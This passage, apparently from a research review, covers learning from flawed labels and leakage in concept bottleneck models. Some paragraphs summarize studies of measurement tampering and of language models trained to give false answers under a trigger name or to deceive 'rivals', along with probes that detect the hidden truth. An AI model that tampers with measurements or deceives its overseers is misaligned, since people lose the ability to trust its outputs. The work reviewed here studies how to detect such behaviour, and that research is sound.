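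Fine-tuning whole models gave the same pattern. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, the student learned these errors much faster than it learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes. They also wrote the supervisor's answer into each question so the student could copy it directly. The average share of the performance gap recovered then fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

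This last test may be closer to the human case than the main results. Nobody had trained the large models to predict what small models would say, but language models learn to predict people. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could make their results too optimistic. A concept head's labelers may be even easier to imitate, because a radiologist's tendency to miss faint lines is probably much simpler than the mistakes of a small language model.

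In the experiment most like a concept bottleneck, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate, to label photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on those labels, using a newer network's fixed features. It was 64.2% accurate, which is better than its labels but well below the 74.9% that the same classifier reached when trained on correct labels.

### Which errors a student inherits

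Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple case. A linear student learns from unlimited examples on top of fixed features and minimizes squared error. Write the labels as f + e, where f is the correct answer and e is the labeler's error. Split any pattern over the inputs into a part P that the student's features can represent and a remainder Q. The student's average squared error is then:

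student's error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The first term is the part of the truth that the features cannot represent, and it would remain even with perfect labels. The second is the part of the labeler's error that the features can represent. The student copies that part in full and filters out the rest. Two equally accurate groups of labelers can therefore train students of different quality. In Li and Cai's example, both groups have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

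This is why a fracture head on fixed layers can copy the labelers' tendency to miss hairline fractures only to the extent that those layers distinguish them from large ones.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reaches a related result for another simple kind of model. If a teacher's errors come mostly from chance variation in its training sample, and the teacher is not already tuned as well as possible, a suitably designed student can always improve on it, meaning that the student's error falls faster as data grow. The paper shows this only in some settings for teachers whose errors come mostly from a lasting bias.

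How much a language model gains from training on another model's labels also seems to depend on more than the labeler's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether the similarity between labeler and student predicts this gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite the work as evidence that the gain also depends on how well the two models complement each other. The student has more to contribute when its mistakes differ from the labeler's.

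### Probes fitted on easy cases

Researchers can also avoid flawed labels by training only on cases where the labels are trustworthy. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, tests whether the result still works on the other cases. Measurement tampering means making the sensors report success when the desired outcome hasn't occurred, as the thief does with the screen in front of the vault's camera. The benchmarks provide a small trusted set with no tampering and a large untrusted set with some. The trusted set leaves out tampering because labeling it would require a further measurement, such as human judgment, that tampering might also corrupt, and because realistic fake examples might be too hard to build.

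Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that Roger and colleagues did not train the correct outcomes into their models, so a detector may fail there because the model does not represent the outcome. Mallen and colleagues therefore built models for which this explanation is less likely. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a particular error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, a sum counted as correct for Bob if its first digit was one too high.

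Mallen and colleagues then fitted probes, small linear classifiers that take the model's activations as input. They trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 for the true answer, which was 75% of the way from a probe that tracked Bob's errors (0.53) to one that tracked the truth in Alice's contexts (0.87). So middle layers often kept the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the output instead.

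*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can copy a flaw in its labels almost completely. Jayabahu gave language models a secret value of 0 or 1, with the task of reporting it truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". In ally conversations, the true value is also the answer the task calls for, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could learn to track either one. One reward-trained model gave false answers to rivals on every test. On its last layer, the ally-fitted probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

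The truth was therefore still available, and the first probe had followed the prescribed answer. Jayabahu's second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the mixture of cases may not explain the whole gain. The task is very easy because the prompt states the secret value, and the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. In versions where the model had to infer the value, no tested model deceived reliably, so the main comparison wasn't possible.

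Jayabahu compared two probes on the same instructed model, one fitted on the current prompt and one carried over from another prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, where the labels are reliable, but in rival conversations the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. This matters for checking a concept head, because perfect accuracy on the ally conversations did not show which fact a probe tracked.

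### Looking for truth without labels

If labels are the source of the trouble, a natural idea is to do without them. Contrast Consistent Search, one of the methods Mallen and colleagues tested, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It presents each question to the model twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and looks for a linear probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ minimize:

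(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two outputs sum to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of outputting 0.5 for everything. The loss is zero when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

Many things besides truth have this property. A labeler who accepts "this wrist is healthy" will reject "this wrist is broken", so a probe for the labeler's opinion also reaches zero loss, even when the labeler has missed a hairline fracture. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that such methods find the most prominent consistent feature in the activations, which may not be what the model has inferred to be true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites experiments in which label-free probes failed to find the truth when another feature was more prominent. It also cites work in which probes trained with truth labels had a similar problem, partly tracking sentence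 length and word frequency.

Mallen and colleagues also found that Contrast Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap when they fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it on all the questions, including Bob's. A similar label-free method fell from 54% to 36%. The supposed advantage of these methods is that they can learn from cases nobody can label, but using such cases made them worse. However, when they worked well on the fitting data, they rarely switched to following the model's false output, whereas probes trained with labels sometimes did.

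### Better labels

A small number of expert labels can help a lot if the network already represents images well. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues kept a pretrained image network fixed and used a Gaussian process, a statistical method, to spread expert labels from each labeled image to similar ones. The experts labeled 340 images per dataset, and after the first 40 they labeled the concepts whose predictions were most uncertain. The table gives the concept F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

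| Images | Share with expert labels | Best model using only vision-language labels | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images | Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 images | Ordinary bottleneck, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn shapes | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

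The outputs were also much better calibrated, so a reading of 0.8 was right about 80% of the time. But the method assumes the experts' labels are correct, so if the experts miss hairline fractures, it will spread that error too.

Flawed labels can still help train the layers below the head. On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues got 72% accuracy from a linear classifier trained with correct labels on a model that had not been fine-tuned. They got 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and then trained the linear classifier with correct ones. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The hospital could likewise train its network on the radiologists' labels and then refit only the fracture head on scans with MRI results.

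Some correct labels seem necessary to determine which labelers to trust. Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data, including any pattern of agreement among the labelers, cannot in general settle this for a given student. For the linear students they study, the number of correct labels needed to choose a good weighting of the labelers depends on how many labelers there are and how they differ, but does not grow with the size of the student's representation.

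Leaving out the cases that labelers get wrong has worked less consistently. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, harder training examples generally gave better results, although large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the weak supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

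People can also correct the concept outputs after training. At 20% random noise, Park and colleagues raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0% by replacing the ten most uncertain of the 112 concept outputs with their true values. Accuracy rose to 85.1% when they also trained the model with a method that favors solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights. At 40% noise, accuracy reached only 12.4% with both measures. Uncertainty is a reasonable guide to random errors, because conflicting labels pull an output toward the middle of its range. But a head that has learned a systematic error, such as classifying every hairline fracture as healthy, will make it with high confidence, so a doctor who checks the most uncertain outputs won't check those scans.

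The evidence for AI-assisted checking is less direct. Mallen and colleagues describe early experiments with AI assistants for human graders as promising, but those experiments did not test whether the resulting labels make concept heads more truthful. ChatGPT agreed poorly with the human bird labels, which suggests that an assistant can add its own errors. Mallen and colleagues note that a second source can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first, as long as the two make different mistakes. An assistant trained on MRI results could therefore catch fractures that the radiologists miss, while one trained on the radiologists' reports would probably miss the same fractures.

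## How can a concept activation come to carry more than its name says?

A concept activation can carry information beyond its named concept even when the labels are correct. Joint training adjusts the concept head's weights to reduce the task loss as well as the concept loss. It computes how a slight change in each activation would affect the task loss and updates the weights accordingly. If raising "fracture present" from 0.90 to 0.91 on certain scans improves the final answer, training will push it up on those scans, whether or not they contain more fractures. The concept loss does little to prevent this, because it barely rises when a well-calibrated output moves so slightly. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the change either, because the output stays on the same side of the threshold.

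### Defining leakage

The usual definition of leakage relies on mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are unrelated, and it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, if A settles a B that was a fair coin flip. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) Write C for the true value of a concept, Ĉ for its activation and Y for the final answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage, following a distinction made by Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025):

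task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

A fracture output should carry some information about whether the patient needs a cast, because the presence of a fracture does. The output leaks if it carries more information about the cast than that. Fractures often come with swelling, so the output may also help predict swelling, but it should do so no better than the true presence of a fracture does.

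These inequalities can count justified uncertainty as leakage. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept could not be determined in any example with one of the two answers. The true concept did not help predict the answer, and thresholded outputs gave 51.9% accuracy. Soft outputs gave 99.7%, because an uncertain output indicated the answer for which the concept could not be determined. The inequalities can also miss leakage when an inaccurate output carries less information about the answer than the true concept does, even though some of the information it carries is unrelated to the concept.

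*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) uses a stricter condition, I(Ĉ; X | C) = 0, where X is the input. Once the true concept C is known, the activation Ĉ must give no further information about the input. This condition detects the leakage that the inequalities miss, but it also forbids giving a blurred fracture a lower value than a clear one. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the usual training loss requires each activation to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information.

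### A message in the second decimal place

Consider a hypothetical group of scans for which a network outputs 0.90 for "fracture present". The output is calibrated, so 90% of the scans show a fracture. Suppose the correct final answer is "yes" for half the group, and fractures are equally common in both halves. The answer depends on bone density, which the network can detect but has no named concept output for. A task head that receives 0.90 for every scan can do no better than assign "yes" a probability of 0.5, which gives a task loss of 0.693 nats.

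Now let the concept head output 0.91 when the answer is "yes" and 0.89 when it is "no". The average concept loss rises from 0.32508 to 0.32564 nats, or by about 0.00056. The task head can now find the answer by checking which side of 0.90 the activation is on, so the task loss can fall almost to zero. Joint training minimizes the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, so the shift pays off as long as:

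λ × 0.00056 < 0.693

λ would have to exceed roughly 1,200 to prevent it. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 on the bird data. Values of λ are not strictly comparable across models with different losses, but these two differ by a factor of about 120,000.

In this example I(C; Y) is zero and I(Ĉ; Y) is 0.693 nats, so the activation, which previously carried no information about the answer, now determines it. Yet the thresholded output is still "fracture" for every scan in the group, and its accuracy is still 90%. An intervention would expose the problem. If a doctor confirms a fracture and sets the activation to 1, the task head receives a value above 0.90 and outputs "yes" every time, which is wrong for half the group.

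The concept loss is so ineffective here because its cost grows with the square of the shift. For a small shift δ away from a calibrated value q:

added concept loss ≈ δ² / (2q(1 − q))

A shift one tenth as large incurs one hundredth of the penalty, but it can reduce the task loss just as much, because the task head can compensate for the smaller difference between the two values with a steeper response. A task head that is a simple logistic classifier needs a weight of about 460 to turn a shift of 0.01 into 99% confidence. For a shift of 0.001, it needs a weight of about 4,600, and λ would have to exceed about 120,000 for the penalty to outweigh the reduction in task loss.

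Training still favors some leakage when the task head is less steep. The concept loss is flat at the calibrated value, so a tiny shift away from that value barely raises the concept loss, while the task loss falls in proportion to the shift. If the steepness of the task head is fixed, raising λ therefore shrinks the leak but doesn't eliminate it.

Several things limit this in practice. Training often penalizes large weights, and even without a penalty they take many steps to grow. Rounding and random noise in the activation can hide a small shift. Activations also vary for legitimate reasons. If the correct activation is 0.90 for some scans and 0.92 for others, then 0.91 could mean "yes" for the first group or "no" for the second, and the activation alone doesn't give the task head enough information to distinguish them. Training may also stop before the two heads have learned a shared code.

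Passing on logits instead of probabilities removes some of this protection. On the logit scale, 0.89 and 0.91 become 2.09 and 2.31, so a weight of about 42 is enough. Outputs near certainty leave even more room for extra information. The logits of 0.999 and 0.9999 are 2.3 apart, but outputting the lower value for a definite fracture adds only 0.0009 nats to the concept loss.

### The first experiments

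In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested for leakage by giving each model only one of the ten concepts used in Koh and colleagues' work on knee x-rays. One concept carries little information about the overall arthritis grade, so a model that relied on it alone should predict the grade poorly. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in the grade.

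| What the task head receives | One concept | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Activations from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Activations from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

When Margeloiu and colleagues used joint training with λ = 1, a single activation was nearly as useful as all ten, and each concept's activation predicted the grade better than the concept's true value did. The activations must therefore have carried information about the grade that was not part of the concepts.

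Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which pixels affected the bird concepts. The output for wing pattern depended on the entire bird, under both independent and joint training. This is weaker evidence, since they suspect that the methods for tracing an output back to pixels may not suit concept bottlenecks.

Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had named outputs for the signs of only the first two numbers. Those signs determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the model has to guess, so knowing only these signs limits its accuracy to 75%. With joint training and λ of 0.1 or less, accuracy exceeded 90%. At λ = 0.1, each named output still predicted its own concept almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. But each also predicted the sign of the third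 number with an AUROC of about 0.75, where an output without leakage would score 0.5.

Outputs can also leak information about one another even when no concept is missing. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model all three concepts, each output still predicted the other two signs with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67, although the signs were independent.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are usually incomplete. If the list omits something the answer depends on, a model without leakage can't be accurate. He trained bird classifiers with 22 named concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73.3%. The second model's concept outputs were almost as good as the first's, with an average AUROC of 93.7% against 93.9%. He calls leakage benign if the representation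 preserves the missing information but keeps it separate from the part that an intervention changes.

This is a good argument for giving a model unnamed activations, but a weaker one for letting "fracture present" encode bone density. A doctor who sees an unnamed activation at least knows that the named concepts don't explain everything. Adding unnamed activations doesn't guarantee that the named ones encode only their own concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabeled third output to their two-concept model, hoping it would encode the missing sign. It didn't do so consistently, and the two named outputs still predicted that sign with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.69.

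### Leakage without joint training

Sequential training does not fully prevent concept outputs from carrying extra information, even though the concept head never receives a gradient from the task loss. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept head with two outputs, "is 4" and "is 5", on images of handwritten digits. They had removed every 4 and 5, so the correct output was "no" for every image. They then froze the concept head and trained a task head to tell from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. If the probabilities had carried only the named concepts, the task head would have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

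A concept activation can carry more than its name says because a probability also reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher value than one that looks nothing like a 4. The two outputs correlated with the main direction of variation among the images (−0.72 and −0.67), and this direction alone distinguished odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler task head, soft outputs gave 67.3% accuracy and thresholded ones 50.5%.

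Lockhart and colleagues give a geometric example. Four clusters of points lie at different heights, and the concept is whether a point is above a dividing line. The cluster just above the line has the answer 0, and the cluster just below it has the answer 1. Farther from the line, the answers are reversed. Knowing only which side a point is on doesn't help predict the answer, and thresholded outputs gave 49.5% accuracy. Soft outputs also show how far a point is from the line, which identifies its cluster, and they raised accuracy to 85.6%.

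A concept activation can carry extra information even when the concept is meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random planes, called each side of a plane a concept, and again predicted whether each digit was even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, thresholded outputs | Accuracy, soft outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
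| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. A large set of soft outputs can therefore pass on most of the information in the image, and good task accuracy is not evidence that the named concepts matter for the task.

How much information leaks this way depends on the network's details. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy on the task, while a sequentially trained model reached 95.9%. Squashing the concept outputs to between 0 and 1 lowered the model's accuracy to 89.5%, because it compressed the differences between confident outputs.

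Unlike in the 0.90 example, training the task head can't add information to the concept head's output. If bone density doesn't affect the fracture output, training on the task won't change that. This fits Margeloiu and colleagues' results, in which sequential training matched or slightly beat the true value for every concept, while joint training beat it by far more. In the test without 4s and 5s, a perfectly trained concept head would have output exactly 0 for every image and leaked nothing. The leak came from small deviations from 0 that the concept loss had not yet removed.

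### When concepts swap meaning

A concept activation can also carry the wrong content instead of extra content. Suppose the answer y is c₁ XOR c₂, meaning that it is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is true. If the concept head inverts both concepts, every answer is still correct:

| True concepts | Inverted outputs | Answer from either |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
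| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both concept outputs are wrong on every input, but this does not raise the task loss. It also does not count as leakage, because an inverted output carries exactly as much information about the answer as the true concept does. If the true concepts are 0 and 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, the answer is correct, but a person who intervenes to correct one output makes the answer wrong.

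In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network on this task using pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, without concept labels. The network learned to give the right answers in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

The outputs were also confidently wrong. If each digit has its own separate probability, outputting 0.5 for both makes all four combinations equally likely, so the answer is no better than chance. The task loss therefore pushes the outputs toward 0 or 1, in whichever direction training happens to find. To represent uncertainty between the two solutions, the network would need to assign probabilities to combinations of concepts, such as 50% to "0 and 1" and 50% to "1 and 0".

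Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts and have studied them mainly in neuro-symbolic models, where fixed logical rules replace a learned task head and there are usually no concept labels. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Since both lead to the same action, a model can confuse them without making a driving error. If the same concept outputs are later used in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

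More data doesn't necessarily help. Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts for the XOR task when the training data contain all four combinations of digits and one network reads both digits together. Two combinations give the answer 0, and the network can report each as itself or as the other, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The answer 1 also has 4, so 4 × 4 = 16 mappings give perfect answers. One of them is correct and 15 are shortcuts. In general, each answer that M combinations can produce multiplies the number of such mappings by M to the power M.

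Whether shortcuts appear therefore depends heavily on the rule that links the concepts to the answer. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of relabeling the concepts that leave every rule satisfied. This theory seems to predict well where shortcuts appear. In experiments reported in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026), trained models learned 94 shortcuts, all at the one level the symmetry analysis had flagged and none at the 48 it had certified.

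An ordinary concept bottleneck model also learns its task head, which leaves more room for shortcuts because the task head can adapt to whatever the concept head outputs. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. For digits from 0 to 4, it counts 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

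They then trained models without concept labels, matched each learned concept to the true one it resembled most, and measured F1 scores. "Object scenes" are computer-drawn images that a logical formula sorts into three classes.

| Task | Answers, learned rule | Concepts, learned rule | Concepts, correct rule supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
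| Object scenes | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The first task has no shortcuts, because its sums are varied enough to determine every digit. In the second task, the models tended to merge digits. Predicting whether a sum is odd only requires the concept head to separate odd digits from even ones, which is simpler than recognizing all ten digits.

### How many concept labels rule out a swap?

In principle, very few labels are enough to rule out shortcuts. If one network reads each digit of the XOR task separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, and a single labeled digit rules it out. If the network reads both digits together, four labeled images are enough, one for each combination, provided the network treats all images of a combination alike. Only one digit in each image needs a label, since the XOR answer then determines the other. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical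 Concepts* (2026) makes the same point about sums. Nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, but one labeled image of each digit is enough to identify which pair is shown.

The number of labels needed can grow quickly when a network takes all the concepts as input together. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case each combination needs its own label.

The labels also don't need much weight in the loss. The true solution and the swapped one have the same task loss, so any label weight λ above zero gives the true one a lower total loss. Leakage is harder to prevent because it lowers the task loss. More labels of the same kind don't help, since activations of 0.89 and 0.91 both agree with the label "fracture".

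Real training needs more labels than these minimum counts. A flexible network can memorize a few labeled images as exceptions and keep the swapped meaning for the rest. With a very small λ, training may also settle on the swapped solution before the labels have much effect. Van Krieken and colleagues consider direct concept labels the most reliable remedy, though an expensive one. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments, concept quality improved as they labeled a larger share of the data, but most methods that don't use concept labels did not improve it.

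Labeling every concept in every example provably gives the concept head the right meanings, but it doesn't guarantee that the task head combines them correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data included every kind of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one, and they tested the models on the missing kind. Without concept labels, the F1 score for the answers was 0.01. With all concept labels it was 0.40, and it reached 0.97 only when they also trained the task head on the true concept values.

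## How is leakage measured, and which training choices reduce it?

Two concept bottleneck models can match in concept and task accuracy even though only one relies on leaked information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) identified three such pairs in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They replaced every concept output with its true value and measured how far task accuracy then fell below that of a task head trained on true values.

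| Data | Difference between the two models | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Points lost after correcting every concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3D shapes | λ = 0.1 or 0.01 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0 and 67 |
| Flat shapes | λ = 5 or 0.5 | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0 and 14 |
| Tables of numbers | Probabilities or logits | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0 and 30 |

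The second 3D-shapes model made no mistakes when run normally, but it was right only about a third of the time when its task head received the true concept values. This happened because the task head had learned to use other information in the activations.

### Scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues turn the definition of task leakage into a score between 0 and 1:

task leakage score = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)) / H(Y)

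H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the concepts. The earlier example, in which 0.91 meant "yes" and 0.89 meant "no", scores the maximum of 1. A second score measures leakage for pairs of concepts.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task leakage score and the accuracy lost under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the outputs for the other concepts. Its correlation with that loss ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also well above zero for hard models with independent training, which Parisini and colleagues regard as free of leakage by construction.

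The task leakage score examines one output at a time, so it misses a message split between two. Suppose one output encodes a random bit, and another encodes the same bit but flips it whenever the answer is "yes". Neither predicts the answer alone, but together they determine it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring all the outputs together:

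leakage = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, Ĉ)

One method measures leakage by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts plus the model's outputs. The estimated leakage is how much lower the second classifier's average loss is. In tests on synthetic data with 30 known levels of leakage, boosted decision trees tracked the true level most reliably. Random forests often gave flat or even negative estimates, although true leakage can't be negative. A low estimate can therefore just mean that the classifier missed the leaked information.

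### Keeping only the uninformative concepts

Debole and colleagues measure leakage by testing how well a model's concept outputs predict the answer when the concepts' true values should predict it poorly. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, train a linear classifier on the weakest one, and add the others one by one. At each step, they compare the F1 score from the model's outputs with the score from the true values. The leakage score is the average of the positive gaps, scaled so its maximum is 1.

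| Model | Drawn shapes | Faces | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bottleneck, expert labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Label-free bottleneck, CLIP's similarity scores | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Bottleneck with Grounding DINO's labels | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The low leakage scores on the birds are weak evidence that those models don't leak. The full set of voted bird labels already identifies the species perfectly, so a model's outputs can hardly predict it better. A model can also have a low leakage score because its outputs are too poor to predict anything. On the drawn shapes, the Grounding DINO model had an F1 score of only 0.52 on the final task. Debole and colleagues add that a linear classifier can miss information that the outputs encode nonlinearly.

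### Retraining on shuffled labels

Park (2026) ran a more drastic test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly reassigning each training image's list of concept labels to another image and retraining several models. The labels kept their overall statistics but no longer described the images they were paired with. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

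On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, chance accuracy is 1%. A hard bottleneck scored 1.0% with shuffled labels. A label-free bottleneck, which learns from CLIP's similarity scores and passes continuous activations to its task head, scored 65.3% with shuffled labels and 64.8% with real ones. On the ten-class version of the dataset, the hard bottleneck again stayed near chance with shuffled labels, while the label-free one was almost as accurate as with real labels.

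*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* explains why random concepts can work so well in a bottleneck fitted to a trained network. Suppose the network's activations vary in m independent directions, and each of K concept outputs is a random weighted sum of those activations. If K is at least m, the task head has at least as many equations as unknowns, so it can recover the activations and classify the image as the original network would, whatever the outputs are called. The paper gives an explicit solution for the linear case. It also argues that K can be much smaller than the number of activations, because the activations of real networks tend to lie near a low-dimensional surface.

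Hard outputs block this calculation. Shuffling also makes them useless because, once labels are unrelated to images, the best prediction for each concept is its overall frequency, and a hard output is then the same for every image. A continuous output can still vary slightly between images. The label-free method also rescales its activations before the task head, which probably makes these small variations easier to use.

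Park had to switch off the filter that normally discards concepts the label-free model predicts poorly, because it would have removed all of them. The result therefore shows how little the design depends on what its concepts mean, but not how much a label-free model leaks in normal use. Hard concepts can still leak, even though the hard model failed in this test. Mahinpei and colleagues' random hard concepts were just as meaningless, but they helped with the task because they depended on the image.

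### Correcting the outputs

Interventions can show whether a task head uses concepts as their names suggest. Park found that giving the hard CIFAR-100 model the true value of every concept raised its accuracy from 62.0% to 75.1%. For the label-free model, correcting 50 of the 892 concepts lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 61.2%. On the ten-class version, correcting 50 of 143 lowered it from 86.7% to 77.8%. Part of these drops may come from the choice of replacement values, since no single activation of a label-free model corresponds to "true". The "true" values also came from CLIP.

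Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance under intervention as a sure sign of leakage, but warn that good performance doesn't rule it out. Their main example is the concept embedding model, which computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes a mixture of the two to the task head. An intervention selects one list, but both can contain anything the network has detected in the image, so correcting the concept doesn't remove the leaked information. On the bird data, removing up to 90% of the named concepts left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that they depend heavily on other information.

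### How leakage responds to training pressure

Leakage generally falls as λ, the weight on the concept labels, rises. Parisini and colleagues found this in datasets of synthetic shapes, birds and skin lesions, and Makonnen and colleagues saw the same trend in a preliminary test on synthetic data. In the 3D-shapes models in the first table, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the loss under intervention from 0 to 67 points, although Parisini and colleagues chose those two models because they differed so much.

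Raising λ reduced leakage only to a minimum above zero, which depended on the model and the data. This fits the earlier argument about small shifts in an activation. Training became unreliable above a λ of about 10. On the tables of numbers, only three of five runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On the 3D shapes, leakage rose again to well above its minimum.

Leakage also depends on what the task head receives. On every dataset, models that passed on logits had a higher minimum leakage than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. In concept embedding models, raising λ increased the information that each concept's list of numbers carried about other concepts. The leakage disappeared from the supervised probabilities but persisted in the lists, which the concept loss doesn't directly constrain.

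Incomplete concept lists increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues shortened the lists on five datasets, for example by keeping 22 of the 112 bird concepts, and trained models at three values of λ. With the shortened lists, a task head trained on the true concepts reached only 66% to 84% accuracy, compared with almost 100% before. At low λ, the full models stayed about as accurate as those with complete lists, because leakage supplied the missing information. At high λ, their accuracy fell. Each dataset had only one shortened list, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly leakage grows as more concepts are removed.

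A task head that is too simple can also cause leakage. A linear head adds up weighted evidence, so it cannot express a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is true". Joint training can then lead the concept head to apply the rule itself and encode the result in its activations. Parisini and colleagues changed the tasks on three datasets so that a linear head given the true concepts was only 69% to 86% accurate. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ usually didn't offset the increase.

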